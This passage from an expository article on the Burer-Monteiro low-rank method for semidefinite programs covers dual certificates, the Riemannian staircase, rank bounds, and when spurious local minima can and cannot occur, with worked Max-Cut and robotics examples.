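When k < d, a second-order critical point can be spurious only if Y has full rank k. Boumal notes that if the optimal X is unique, every second-order critical point has rank r* or rank k. Having k > r* makes rank deficiency possible but does not guarantee it; the next section covers when it is certain.

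### Constraints and the dual certificate

In a factorised SDP, the gradient of the cost ⟨C, YYᵀ⟩ is 2CY and the gradient of the constraint ⟨Aᵢ, YYᵀ⟩ = bᵢ is 2AᵢY. At a critical point of the constrained problem, the cost gradient is a combination of the constraint gradients, with weights μ₁, …, μₘ called Lagrange multipliers. Write A*(μ) for the sum of the matrices μᵢAᵢ, and let

S = C − A*(μ)

The critical point condition is then SY = 0, and S takes over the role of ∇φ(X). If S is positive semidefinite, every feasible X′ satisfies

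⟨C, X′⟩ = ⟨S, X′⟩ + Σμᵢbᵢ ≥ Σμᵢbᵢ = ⟨C, X⟩

The last equality holds because SY = 0 implies ⟨S, X⟩ = 0. So X is optimal, and S is a dual certificate, meaning a matrix that proves optimality by having no negative eigenvalues. In 2003 Burer and Monteiro showed that this test is valid for any number of columns. The test does not depend on how the search found Y.

The spare-column argument also carries over. A direction D keeps the constraints satisfied to first order if ⟨AᵢY, D⟩ = 0 for every i. Every D = uwᵀ meets this condition, because the inner product is uᵀAᵢYw and Yw = 0. The curvature along uwᵀ is 2uᵀSu, so S is positive semidefinite at any rank-deficient second-order critical point. The corollary for k ≥ d also holds, since if Y is invertible, S = 0 and every feasible matrix has the same cost.

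Boumal and colleagues proved this version under a regularity condition, which holds, for example, when the matrices A₁Y, …, AₘY are linearly independent at every feasible Y. Max-Cut satisfies it because the only nonzero row of AᵢY is the i-th row of Y, which has length one. The multipliers are μᵢ = (CX)ᵢᵢ, so S differs from C only on the diagonal and is as sparse as the graph.

In the triangle from the first section, C is 1 off the diagonal and 0 on it, and the weight of the cut is 3/2 − ⟨C, X⟩/4. For the three vectors 120 degrees apart, each μᵢ is −1, so S is the matrix of all ones. Its eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0, so S is positive semidefinite and the relaxed value of 2.25 is optimal.

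With one column, an optimal split is y = (1, 1, −1), which cuts two edges. The multipliers are 0, 0 and −2, and S has rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 3, 0 and −1, so S is not positive semidefinite, and the split is optimal for k = 1 but not for the SDP.

A certificate that narrowly fails still bounds the gap to the optimum. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is −δ and every feasible matrix X′ has trace R, then ⟨S, X′⟩ ≥ −δR, so the objective value at a critical point is at most δR above the optimum. In 2005 Burer and Monteiro used this to compute lower bounds for their solutions. On a Max-Cut graph with 10,000 vertices, the smallest eigenvalue was −0.00018, the objective value was −7,744, and the lower bound was −7,745.

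Their bounds were looser on SDPs for the maximum stable set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. On one 300-vertex graph, the objective value was −10.07 and the bound was −11.99. Tightening a stopping tolerance a hundredfold moved the bound to −10.25 and tripled the running time, but left the objective value unchanged to four digits. A factor can therefore be nearly optimal well before the bound is tight enough to certify it.

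Boumal and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the corollary. If k = d + 1, the gradient has length at most ε, and no curvature is below −δ, then the cost exceeds the optimum by at most (ε√R + δR)/2, where R is now the largest trace of any feasible matrix. This bound holds for every cost matrix if the feasible set is bounded and the regularity condition holds. It explicitly limits the error at the approximate second-order critical points that algorithms find in practice.

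### Adding a column when the certificate fails

The lemma and the certificate together give an algorithm that needs no advance knowledge of the optimal rank. Journée, Bach and colleagues (2008), in *Low-rank optimization for semidefinite convex problems*, proposed it for convex costs, and Boumal later named it the Riemannian staircase, after the curved (Riemannian) surface that the constraints define. It runs as follows:

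1. Choose a small k and run a local search until it reaches a critical point Y.
2. Compute the multipliers, the matrix S, and its smallest eigenvalue λ with unit eigenvector v.
3. If λ ≥ 0, up to a small tolerance, stop: YYᵀ is optimal.
4. Otherwise append a zero column to get [Y, 0], move a short way along [0, v] so that the cost falls, and return to step 1 with k + 1 columns.

Appending a zero column changes neither X nor S, so [Y, 0] is still a critical point, but it is rank-deficient. The curvature along [0, v] is 2λ, which is negative, so a short enough step in that direction lowers the cost. This argument holds even if Y was a saddle at width k.

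In the triangle, the eigenvector with eigenvalue −1 is (1, −1, 0)/√2. The split had put vertices 1 and 2 in the same group. The algorithm adds a second dimension and moves them apart along it. If they sit at angles θ and −θ and vertex 3 stays at 180 degrees, the cost is 2cos 2θ − 4cos θ. This falls from −2 at θ = 0 to −3 at θ = 60 degrees, where the three vectors are 120 degrees apart.

The cost never rises from one width to the next. By the bound above, if Y is a critical point whose cost exceeds the optimum by g, then λ is at most −g/R, so the saddle at [Y, 0] has strong downward curvature when Y's cost is far from optimal. If each search ends at a second-order critical point, the corollary implies that the algorithm stops at k = d at the latest. Journée and colleagues tested the algorithm on Max-Cut and sparse principal component analysis, and it stopped at widths far below d.

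Checking whether Y is rank-deficient takes less computation. If it is, the lemma proves optimality without an eigenvalue computation. Journée and colleagues used this test only at the initial width, counting singular values above 10⁻⁶. The test can succeed only when k exceeds the optimal rank, and when it fails it gives no direction in which to continue. According to Journée and colleagues, Burer and Monteiro's algorithm relied on rank and had to start each wider problem from a random factor, so its objective value did not fall steadily from one width to the next.

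### Use in robotics

Robotics is a major application of the staircase. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot maps its surroundings by estimating its own positions and orientations from noisy relative measurements. The orientations are rotation matrices, so the fitting problem is non-convex, and a local search can return a badly wrong map without warning. Because the cost and constraints are quadratic, the problem can be relaxed to an SDP in the same way as Max-Cut. If the noise is not too large, the SDP typically has an optimal matrix whose rank equals the dimension of the space (2 or 3), and the factor of that matrix is then the best possible estimate.

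According to *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (Xu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), essentially all large-scale solvers that certify their answers to such problems use the staircase. Building such a solver used to require specialised code for each type of problem. Most robotics software instead starts from a factor graph, a diagram that links each measurement to the few unknowns it depends on, and automatically derives a local search from it. Xu and colleagues proved that the factorised SDP has a factor graph with the same links, but with more columns in each unknown. An existing library can therefore run step 1 at every width. Each constraint involves only one unknown, so a computer can find the multipliers by solving small least-squares problems in parallel.

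Xu and colleagues tested this on 14 standard datasets for which the SDP relaxation is exact, meaning its optimal value equals that of the original problem. From random starts, their method certified a solution on all 14, using three to five columns. The largest three-dimensional dataset, Rim, has 10,093 robot poses, which gives the matrix X more than 40,000 rows. The objective values were close to those of specialised solvers. The largest relative gap was on the Victoria dataset, 468.0 against 466.0, even though the certificate had passed. The test accepted any smallest eigenvalue above −0.001, so the error is bounded only by 0.001 times the trace of the optimal matrix, which can be large when the matrix includes squared distances.

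A second test started from the path implied by the robot's motion measurements. An ordinary local search reached the global optimum on nine of the 14 datasets. On those nine, the certificate passed at the initial width, and the staircase took about as long as the ordinary search. On the other five, the ordinary search stopped at a spurious solution, while the staircase added columns and found the optimum. On Rim, the staircase reduced the objective value from 15,100 to 5,461 but took 81 seconds, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary search.

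The SDP relaxation was not exact on eight further datasets, where some measurements were distances without directions. For these, the certificate applies to the SDP and gives only a lower bound for the original problem. After rounding and a final local search, all eight solutions were within 13 per cent of optimal, and seven were within 6 per cent.

### Origins of the lemma

The argument first appears in Burer and Monteiro's 2005 paper, as a theorem about sequences of approximate critical points. If every factor in a bounded sequence is rank-deficient, and the gradient, the constraint violations and any negative curvature tend to zero, then every limit of the matrices YYᵀ is optimal. Burer and Monteiro could not show that their algorithm produced rank-deficient factors, so they added the extra term mentioned in the first section.

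That term is a small multiple of det(YᵀY), which is zero when Y is rank-deficient and positive otherwise. Suppose that Y has full rank and that k(k + 1)/2 > m + 1. Replacing YYᵀ with Y(I + δΔ)Yᵀ, where Δ is a symmetric k-by-k matrix, keeps the cost and all the constraint values fixed if Δ satisfies m + 1 linear equations. Since Δ has k(k + 1)/2 free entries, some nonzero Δ satisfies them all.

This replacement multiplies the determinant by det(I + δΔ), the product of the factors 1 + δλⱼ over the eigenvalues λⱼ of Δ. The slope of this product at δ = 0 is Σλⱼ, and if the slope is zero, the second derivative there is −Σλⱼ², which is negative. Some arbitrarily small δ therefore lowers the determinant while leaving the rest of the modified objective unchanged. So Y is not a local minimum, and every local minimum of the modified objective is rank-deficient.

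A proposition in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2008) covers any twice differentiable convex function with compact level sets, without linear constraints. The paper recommends trying a small k and checking whether the local minimum found is rank-deficient. Journée and colleagues added linear constraints and the corollary for k = d. They stated both results for local minima, but Boumal and colleagues point out that Journée's proof for rank-deficient points needs only second-order criticality. In 2014 Benjamin Haeffele, Eric Young and René Vidal proved a counterpart for products UVᵀ of two different factors, with certain penalties on the columns of U and V. They showed that a local minimum is global if some column of U and the matching column of V are both zero.

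None of these results guarantees that a local search on the original SDP, without the determinant term, ends at a rank-deficient factor. Whether the final factor is rank-deficient depends on how k compares with the number of constraints m.

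## How many columns rule out bad local minima for almost every semidefinite program?

For an SDP with m constraints, about √(2m) columns are enough, however large d is. Every second-order critical point of the factorised problem is then globally optimal for almost every cost matrix. This number comes from the Barvinok-Pataki bound, a theorem about the convex problem, which Burer and Monteiro used to choose the width of their factor. The proof that it also rules out spurious second-order critical points came more than a decade later.

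### Extreme points have low rank

A face of a convex set is a convex subset F such that any segment in the set with an interior point in F lies entirely in F. The faces of a cube are its corners, its edges, its square sides and the cube itself. A single-point face, such as a corner of the cube, is called an extreme point. A linear function on a compact convex set reaches its minimum at some extreme point, so an SDP with a compact feasible set has an optimal matrix that is an extreme point of that set.

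The rank of an extreme point cannot be large. Take a feasible X = YYᵀ of rank r, where Y has r columns, and change it to Y(I + tΔ)Yᵀ with Δ symmetric, as in the determinant argument of the previous section. The result is positive semidefinite for all small t, positive or negative, and it satisfies the constraints if Δ solves the m linear equations ⟨YᵀAᵢY, Δ⟩ = 0. If the r(r + 1)/2 free entries of Δ outnumber the equations, a nonzero solution exists, X lies in the middle of a segment of feasible matrices, and X is not extreme. So every extreme point satisfies

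r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m

Alexander Barvinok published a proof in 1995 that SDPs have optimal matrices of such low rank. Pataki (1998) independently reached the same bound in *On the Rank of Extreme Matrices in Semidefinite Programs*.

Boumal and colleagues show that the smallest face containing X consists of all matrices Y(I + Δ)Yᵀ for which Δ solves the same equations and I + Δ is positive semidefinite. Its dimension is r(r + 1)/2 minus the number of independent equations, so it is at least r(r + 1)/2 − m.

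For Max-Cut with three vertices, X has three free entries, and the feasible set looks like a tetrahedron with bulging sides. Its four corners, joined by six straight edges, are the rank-1 matrices for the four ways to group the vertices (all together, or one of them apart). On one edge, the vectors of vertices 1 and 2 coincide, and their inner product with the vector of vertex 3 runs from 1 to −1. The equations for vertices 1 and 2 are identical there, so only two equations restrict the three entries of Δ, which can still vary in one direction. Every other point on the bulging sides is an extreme point of rank 2, including the optimum for the triangle, where the three vectors are 120 degrees apart.

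The Max-Cut SDP for a graph with 100 vertices has m = 100 constraints. The largest r with r(r + 1)/2 ≤ 100 is 13, so an optimal matrix of rank at most 13 exists for every cost matrix. With 13 columns, the factorised problem has the same minimum as the SDP, but this alone does not prevent a local search from stopping at a higher value.

### Why flat faces were hard to dismiss

Suppose Y is a critical point of full rank k, with k(k + 1)/2 > m. Then the face around X = YYᵀ has positive dimension, and the cost is constant on it, because SY = 0 implies ⟨S, X′⟩ = 0 and hence ⟨C, X′⟩ = Σμᵢbᵢ for every X′ = Y(I + Δ)Yᵀ on the face. Together with the lemma on rank-deficient factors, this shows that with this many columns, a spurious local minimum can exist only on a positive-dimensional face where the cost is constant. Burer and Monteiro allowed for this exception in 2005.

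On any given face with more than one point, the cost is constant only for a measure-zero set of matrices C, because any two distinct points X and X′ in the face must satisfy ⟨C, X′ − X⟩ = 0. But an SDP can have uncountably many faces, and a union of uncountably many measure-zero sets can have positive measure. In a solid cone, for example, a straight line runs from the tip to each point of the rim, and a positive fraction of all linear functions is constant along at least one of those lines. A proof that the exception is negligible therefore has to treat all the faces at once.

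### Counting dimensions

Boumal and colleagues did this by counting the dimensions of the set of bad cost matrices.

**Theorem.** Suppose the feasible set of the SDP is compact, the matrices A₁Y, …, AₘY are linearly independent at every feasible Y with k columns, and k(k + 1)/2 > m. Then for almost every cost matrix C, every second-order critical point Y is a global minimum, and YYᵀ is optimal for the SDP.

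The second assumption, the regularity condition from the previous section, makes the feasible factors a smooth surface of dimension kd − m. A weaker version of the condition allows redundant constraints, with m replaced by the number of independent constraints. Compactness guarantees that a minimum exists and that an algorithm's iterates stay bounded, but the dimension count does not use it.

*Proof.* Let Y be a critical point of full rank k. Then SY = 0, so the k independent columns of Y all lie in the kernel of S, and S has rank at most d − k. Since S = C − A*(μ),

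C = S + A*(μ)

The cost matrix is therefore the sum of a symmetric matrix of rank at most d − k and a combination of the constraint matrices.

To find how many parameters describe S, first choose the k-dimensional subspace on which it vanishes, which takes k(d − k) parameters. Then choose a symmetric matrix on the remaining d − k dimensions, which takes (d − k)(d − k + 1)/2. The sum simplifies to d(d + 1)/2 − k(k + 1)/2. The multipliers μ add at most m more, so the cost matrices that allow a full-rank critical point lie in a set of dimension at most

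m + d(d + 1)/2 − k(k + 1)/2

All symmetric d-by-d matrices together form a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2. If k(k + 1)/2 > m, the bad set has a lower dimension than that space, and so has measure zero. For every other C, all critical points are rank-deficient, and the lemma makes the second-order ones globally optimal. ∎

For Max-Cut with 100 vertices, the space of cost matrices has dimension 5,050. With 14 columns, the bad set has dimension at most 5,050 − 105 + 100 = 5,045. With 13 columns, the bound is 5,059, which is larger than the whole space and so excludes nothing.

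The count applies to every full-rank critical point on any face, uses only the first-order condition, and does not depend on the algorithm. Boumal and colleagues point to the Riemannian trust-region method, which minimises a local quadratic model at each step while staying on the surface of feasible factors. It converges to second-order critical points from any feasible start, so for almost every C it converges to the global minimum.

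The theorem covers almost every cost matrix, but the costs in an application may all belong to the exceptional set. For example, there are only finitely many unweighted graphs on d vertices, and a finite set has measure zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular graph. Boumal and colleagues left open whether the result fails for any cost when k(k + 1)/2 > m, which the next section discusses.

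### One column fewer

Waldspurger and Waters proved that the theorem remains true under the slightly weaker condition

k(k + 1)/2 + k > m

The extra k comes from the second-order condition, which the dimension count ignores. Suppose Y is a spurious second-order critical point. Then Y has full rank, and S has an eigenvector u with eigenvalue −λ < 0. Since SY = 0, u is orthogonal to the columns of Y. Consider the directions D = uwᵀ + YR, where w is any vector with k entries and R is any symmetric k-by-k matrix. These directions have k + k(k + 1)/2 parameters, which must satisfy m linear equations for the constraints to hold to first order. Since Y is a second-order critical point and the curvature along D is −2λ‖w‖², every solution of these equations has w = 0.

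The solutions with w = 0 are exactly the matrices R that move X within its own face. There are at least k + k(k + 1)/2 − m independent ones, so the face around a spurious second-order critical point has at least that dimension. Boumal and colleagues had already proved this bound by a different route. Every spurious second-order critical point therefore lies on a flat face of positive dimension whenever k(k + 1)/2 + k > m, even if k(k + 1)/2 ≤ m.

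Waldspurger and Waters used this face to show that bad costs are rare. They consider the map that takes Y, S and μ, with SY = 0, to the cost C = S + A*(μ). Every bad cost is a value of this map. Let X′ be another matrix in the face around X, so that X′ − X = YRYᵀ for some R. If Y, S and μ change slightly, the part of the change in C due to μ is orthogonal to X′ − X, because both matrices satisfy the constraints. The part due to S is orthogonal to it as well. If the changes in S and Y are Ṡ and Ẏ, then SY = 0 implies ṠY = −SẎ, and

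⟨Ṡ, YRYᵀ⟩ = ⟨ṠY, YR⟩ = −⟨SẎ, YR⟩ = −⟨Ẏ, SYR⟩ = 0

Near a bad cost, small changes in the map's inputs therefore cannot move C in the direction X′ − X to first order. Sard's theorem implies that the values a smooth map takes at such points form a set of measure zero.

The improvement saves at most one column. Its main value is that it meets a matching negative result, also by Waldspurger and Waters. If k(k + 1)/2 + k ≤ m, the Max-Cut SDP has a set of cost matrices of positive measure for which the optimal matrix is unique and has rank 1, while the problem with k columns has a spurious local minimum. For 100 vertices, the two results and the older theorem combine as follows:

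| Columns k | k(k + 1)/2 | k(k + 1)/2 + k | Max-Cut with d = m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78 | 90 | spurious local minima for a positive-measure set of costs |
| 13 | 91 | 104 | no spurious second-order critical points for almost every cost (Waldspurger and Waters) |
| 14 | 105 | 119 | the same, already by the theorem of Boumal and colleagues |

At d = 10,000 the sharp number is 140 columns, against the 141 in the first section.

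### A spurious minimum on a ring of five vertices

For k = 2 the threshold k(k + 1)/2 + k is 5, and failures do begin with five vertices. In one example, the five vertices form a ring and Cᵢⱼ is −1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, so the cost is lowest when neighbouring vectors point the same way. At the optimum all five vectors are equal, so X is the all-ones matrix, which has rank 1, and the cost is −10.

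The five vectors can also be spread evenly around the circle, each 72 degrees from the next. The cost is then −10 cos 72°, or about −3.09. If the gaps between neighbours change by small angles εᵢ, which must add up to zero, the cost changes by about cos 72° · Σεᵢ². This is positive unless every gap stays the same, in which case the vectors have only rotated together. The arrangement is a spurious local minimum because the vectors wind once around the circle and cannot unwind unless some neighbours first move further apart.

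The certificate S = C + 2 cos 72° · I has smallest eigenvalue −1.38, with an eigenvector whose five entries are equal. A third column would let all the vectors tilt out of the plane in the same direction, and the cost would fall to −10.

A slight change to the entries of C shifts this local minimum a little but cannot remove it, because the curvature is strictly positive in every direction except rotation. The optimum also keeps rank 1. Every cost matrix in a small ball around C therefore has a bad local minimum, and this ball has positive measure.

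With four vertices in a ring and two columns, k(k + 1)/2 + k = 5 exceeds m = 4, so the positive theorem applies. Vectors spaced 90 degrees apart around the ring still form a critical point with cost 0, while the optimum is −8. All curvature vanishes there because cos 90° = 0, so the point is a spurious second-order critical point. A cubic term makes it a saddle rather than a local minimum. This ring's matrix C belongs to the exceptional set of measure zero, and almost any small change to its entries removes the spurious second-order critical points.

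### Building a bad cost in general

To construct bad costs for other SDPs and larger k, Waldspurger and Waters first choose a rank-1 extreme point X₀ = x₀x₀ᵀ and a feasible Y of full rank k, with x₀ outside the span of Y's columns. They then look for a cost matrix that makes X₀ optimal and Y a local minimum.

To make Y a critical point, they require CY = 0, so its multipliers are zero and its cost is 0. To make X₀ optimal, they need multipliers μ and a positive semidefinite certificate S₁ with C = S₁ + A*(μ) and S₁x₀ = 0. These requirements restrict A*(μ) = C − S₁ in two ways:

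- x₀ᵀA*(μ)Y = 0, which is k equations.
- YᵀA*(μ)Y = −YᵀS₁Y, which must be negative definite. Setting it equal to −I gives k(k + 1)/2 equations.

There are m unknown multipliers, so if the equations are independent, they have a solution when k(k + 1)/2 + k ≤ m, which gives the threshold. The objective value at X₀ is then Σμᵢbᵢ = −trace(YᵀS₁Y) = −k, which is lower than the value at Y.

To make S₁ positive semidefinite and the curvature at Y positive, Waldspurger and Waters add a large multiple of the identity to both C and S₁ on the directions orthogonal to x₀ and to the columns of Y. This leaves the equations above unchanged and makes the curvature positive in every direction that leaves the span of x₀ and Y's columns. Within that span, they assume that only rotations of Y satisfy the constraints to first order. This assumption also guarantees that the equations are independent. They prove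 it for Max-Cut and expect it to hold for almost all constraints when k(k + 1)/2 + k ≤ m, though they give an example where it fails. The last step, as for the ring, is to show that both solutions survive small changes to C.

If the optimum has rank r instead of 1, the first set grows to kr equations, and the construction needs k(k + 1)/2 + kr ≤ m. For r ≥ 2 this leaves a gap between the two theorems. Waldspurger and Waters found a Max-Cut problem in the gap that also has a spurious local minimum, with six vertices, two columns and an optimum of rank 2. They do not know whether this always happens in the gap.

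The set of cost matrices with bad local minima can have positive measure and still be small, and even when a bad minimum exists, local search from a random start may be unlikely to reach it. Waldspurger and Waters note that local search usually works as soon as k is slightly larger than the rank of the optimum, which is often 1 or 2 even when √(2m) is in the hundreds. Because of their result, any proof that local search works with fewer than about √(2m) columns must use some property of the cost matrix.

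### Approximate critical points

A real algorithm stops after finitely many steps, when the gradient is small but not zero. Then SY is only close to zero, S is only close to a matrix of rank d − k, and C need only be close to the bad set, whose neighbourhood has positive volume even though the set itself has none. For example, a cost matrix very near that of the four-vertex ring may have no exact spurious point but still have a point where the gradient and any negative curvature are too small for the algorithm to detect.

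The result of Boumal and colleagues for approximate points covers every cost matrix but needs k = d + 1. Later work keeps k near √(2m) by using smoothed analysis, a technique first developed to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is usually fast despite its bad worst cases. The proofs add a small random perturbation of size σ to an arbitrary cost matrix and show that the guarantee then holds with high probability.

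Bhojanapalli, Boumal and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed analysis for low-rank solutions to semidefinite programs in quadratic penalty form*, first remove the constraints by adding a penalty to the cost:

minimise ⟨C, YYᵀ⟩ + ρ Σ(⟨Aᵢ, YYᵀ⟩ − bᵢ)²

where ρ is a large constant. This is a convex function of X, so the lemma on rank-deficient factors applies directly. Its gradient in X is C plus a combination of the constraint matrices, so the dimension count also goes through and gives the same condition, k(k + 1)/2 > m. The regularity condition is no longer necessary. Some exclusion of costs is, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues construct a penalised problem that has a spurious second-order critical point even with d − 1 columns.

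For approximate points, Bhojanapalli and colleagues add Gaussian noise to C and prove that k of order √m, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for near-optimality when the feasible set is compact or C is positive definite. Jin and colleagues' gradient descent with random jumps then finds a nearly optimal factor. With less noise in C, the algorithm must reach a smaller gradient before it can stop. However, this approach solves the penalised problem, and satisfying the constraints accurately can require a very large ρ, which makes the problem numerically difficult. Bhojanapalli and colleagues do not bound the remaining constraint violation.

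*Smoothed analysis of the low-rank approach for smooth semidefinite programs* (2018) keeps the constraints exact, but its guarantee requires k(k + 1)/2 to be at least roughly 4.5m times a logarithm that grows as σ shrinks. Even if the logarithm were only 1, this condition would require 30 columns for Max-Cut with 100 vertices.

### Polynomial time

*Polynomial time guarantees for the Burer-Monteiro method* (Cifuentes and Moitra, 2019) lowered the condition back to k(k + 1)/2 > m by measuring the size of a neighbourhood of the bad set. Suppose the gradient condition holds to accuracy ε₁ (‖SY‖ ≤ ε₁), and the curvature condition holds along all directions that violate the constraints by at most γ to first order. Let ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which the constraint map X ↦ (⟨A₁, X⟩, …, ⟨Aₘ, X⟩) stretches a matrix. There are two cases.

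If the smallest singular value of Y is at most γ/‖A‖, Y is almost rank-deficient, so the spare-column argument still works approximately and X is nearly optimal. Otherwise, ‖SY‖ ≤ ε₁ implies that S lies within δ = ε₁‖A‖/γ of a matrix of rank at most d − k, so the cost matrix lies in a tube of radius δ around the bad set.

The volume of such a tube shrinks quickly with δ when the set inside it has few dimensions. In ordinary space, a thin tube around a curve has volume proportional to δ², because a curve has two dimensions fewer than the space. The bad set has at least k(k + 1)/2 − m dimensions fewer than the space of cost matrices. If C is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius σ, Cifuentes and Moitra bound the probability that a spurious approximate point exists by

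4e · δ^(k(k+1)/2 − m) · (3κ)ᵐ · (4d³/σ)^(k(k+1)/2)

where κ is ‖A‖ times a bound on the size of the multipliers, and δ must be below σ/4d³. The probability goes to zero with δ whenever k(k + 1)/2 > m. But if k(k + 1)/2 is only m + 1, a single factor of δ has to outweigh m factors of 3κ and m + 1 factors of 4d³/σ, so the required accuracy is exponentially small in m.

A few more columns solve this. If k(k + 1)/2 exceeds (1 + η)m by a small margin for some fixed η > 0, δ only needs to be of order (σ/4d³)^(1 + 1/η), times a constant that depends on κ and η, which is polynomial in d and σ. Cifuentes and Moitra also give an algorithm that reaches this accuracy in polynomially many evaluations of the cost and constraints, if it starts close to a feasible factor. Its output is nearly optimal for the perturbed problem, and optimal for the original one up to an error of order σ.

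With η = 1, which means 20 columns for Max-Cut with 100 vertices, the polynomial bound on the number of evaluations grows as (4d³/σ)¹², or d³⁶ for fixed σ. The theorem shows that the method does not need exponential time on perturbed problems, but the bound is not a useful estimate of running time because practical solvers need far fewer steps.

Finding a feasible factor to start from can be hard, because the constraints are quadratic equations in Y and solving general quadratic equations is NP-hard. In Max-Cut it is trivial, because any matrix with rows of length one is feasible. For other SDPs, Cifuentes and Moitra minimise the total squared violation Σ(⟨Aᵢ, YYᵀ⟩ − bᵢ)² over Y. They prove that this also takes polynomial time under the same condition on k, provided that the feasible set is compact and the constraint matrices are given a small random perturbation.

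### Constraint sets that are not smooth

Many SDPs have inequality constraints or several semidefinite matrices, and their factorised feasible sets have corners. *On the Burer-Monteiro method for general semidefinite programs* (Cifuentes, 2019) extends the generic theorem to these problems without assuming regularity. An inequality that is strict at Y has a multiplier of zero, so C is the sum of a matrix of rank at most d − k and a combination of the constraints that hold with equality at Y. There are finitely many sets of such constraints, and the dimension count applies to each. The condition becomes k(k + 1)/2 > m′, where m′ is the largest number of independent constraints that can hold with equality simultaneously.

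One application is minimising a convex quadratic function over n integers. A standard SDP relaxation has n inequalities and one equality, so the condition for almost every cost is k(k + 1)/2 > n + 1. For problems with several semidefinite matrices, Cifuentes factorises some, leaves the others as they are, and proves a similar bound for each factor.

The theorem covers only second-order critical points, which by definition have multipliers. Without the regularity condition, a local minimum may have none. For example, take 2-by-2 matrices with constraints X₁₁ = 0 and X₂₂ = 1 and cost 2X₁₂. The only feasible matrix has X₁₂ = 0, so every feasible Y is a global minimum. Its first row is zero and its second row, y₂, has length one. The first row of CY is y₂, while the first rows of A₁Y and A₂Y are zero, so no multipliers can satisfy SY = 0. The factorised problem therefore has no critical points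 in this sense, and the theorem holds vacuously, as it does for every cost with C₁₂ ≠ 0. In a larger problem of this kind, a search could stop at a local minimum that the theorem does not cover.

Cifuentes closes this gap when the constraint matrices, rather than the cost, are generic. If k(k + 1)/2 > m and C has rank above d − k, there are no spurious second-order critical points for almost every choice of the matrices Aᵢ. If the numbers bᵢ are also all nonzero, the regularity condition holds at every feasible Y, so the guarantee extends to every local minimum. The result covers C = I, for example, since the identity has full rank. The problem is then to minimise ‖Y‖² subject to the constraints.

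## Which semidefinite programs keep bad local minima, and which need only a few columns?

With about √(2d) columns, the factorised Max-Cut problem has no spurious second-order critical points for almost every cost matrix. Boumal and colleagues left open whether any exceptions exist. In *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound*, O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan (2022) proved that they do, since for every d ≥ 4 and every number of columns k from 2 to d/2, some cost matrix gives the factorised problem a spurious local minimum. But many cost matrices from applications need only a few columns, however large d is.

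### A bad local minimum with eight vertices

Take d = 8 and k = 4. Since k(k + 1)/2 = 10 exceeds m = 8, the generic theorem applies. Let **1** be the column of ones and let M be the 4-by-4 matrix I − 0.3·**11**ᵀ, which has 0.7 on the diagonal and −0.3 elsewhere. The cost matrix and the factor are

C = [[M, M], [M, M]], Y = [I; −I]

The eight rows of Y are the unit vectors in both directions along four perpendicular axes, and the rows for vertices i and i + 4 point in opposite directions.

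Both halves of CY equal M − M = 0, so the gradient is zero and Y is a critical point with cost 0. All its multipliers are zero, so S = C.

*The curvature.* A direction D preserves the row lengths to first order if each of its rows is perpendicular to the same row of Y. The upper and lower halves of D then have zero diagonals, and so does their sum G. The curvature along D is

2⟨C, DDᵀ⟩ = 2⟨M, GGᵀ⟩ = 2 Σⱼ gⱼᵀMgⱼ

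where gⱼ is the j-th column of G. The j-th entry of gⱼ is zero, so the j-th term involves only the 3-by-3 block of M left after deleting row j and column j. That block has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. It is positive definite, so no direction has negative curvature, and Y is a second-order critical point.

The full matrix M has a negative eigenvalue, 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, in the direction **1**. If all eight vectors are equal, the cost is the sum of the entries of C, which is 4(4 × 0.7 − 12 × 0.3) = −3.2. This is the global minimum, because the multipliers there are all −0.4 and the certificate C + 0.4I has no negative eigenvalues. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.4 (four times) and 2.4 (three times).

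Some directions at Y have zero curvature, so the second-order test cannot show that Y is a local minimum, but a direct calculation can. For a feasible factor near Y, let E be the matrix with rows eᵢ = yᵢ + yᵢ₊₄. The cost is then ⟨M, EEᵀ⟩. Because yᵢ and yᵢ₊₄ both have length one, eᵢ is perpendicular to yᵢ − yᵢ₊₄, which is close to twice the i-th axis. The diagonal entries of E are therefore tiny compared with ‖E‖, and the argument about 3-by-3 blocks gives a cost of at least 0.1‖E‖² minus a much smaller term. O'Carroll and colleagues gave a different proof, following gradient descent from nearby points and showing that opposite vectors realign at a geometric rate while the cost never rises.

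For k below d/2, the same construction works on 2k of the vertices, with zero cost on the rest. The ring of four vertices from the previous section is a borderline case with k = 2. Its M has 0 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so the 1-by-1 blocks are zero rather than positive, and the point is a saddle. Adding any cost between 0 and 1 to each pair of opposite corners makes the point a local minimum. Some of O'Carroll and colleagues' examples have no negative entries, so they are ordinary Max-Cut problems on weighted graphs.

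### Why a random perturbation removes the trap

The point Y lies on a face where the cost is constant. For any 4-by-4 correlation matrix R (positive semidefinite, with ones on the diagonal), the matrix X = [[R, −R], [−R, R]] is feasible and has cost 0. These matrices form a six-dimensional face, which is the exception that Burer and Monteiro could not rule out in 2005.

Only some points on this face are second-order critical. The curvature along a direction G, whose i-th row gᵢ is perpendicular to yᵢ, is 2(Σ‖gᵢ‖² − 0.3‖Σgᵢ‖²). The largest possible ratio of ‖Σgᵢ‖² to Σ‖gᵢ‖² is 4 minus the smallest eigenvalue of R, so a point on the face is second-order critical exactly when that eigenvalue is at least 2/3. Y meets this condition because R = I there, so the eigenvalue is 1.

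A small random change to C adds a linear function of R to the cost on the face. This function is almost never constant, so gradient descent moves slowly along the face. A non-constant linear function has no stationary point in the interior of a convex set, so the descent cannot settle before R approaches the boundary, where its smallest eigenvalue is zero. Once that eigenvalue drops below 2/3, negative curvature appears and the cost can fall towards −3.2. A weaker perturbation gives a gentler slope and slower movement, so the smoothed-analysis guarantees require a smaller gradient when σ is small.

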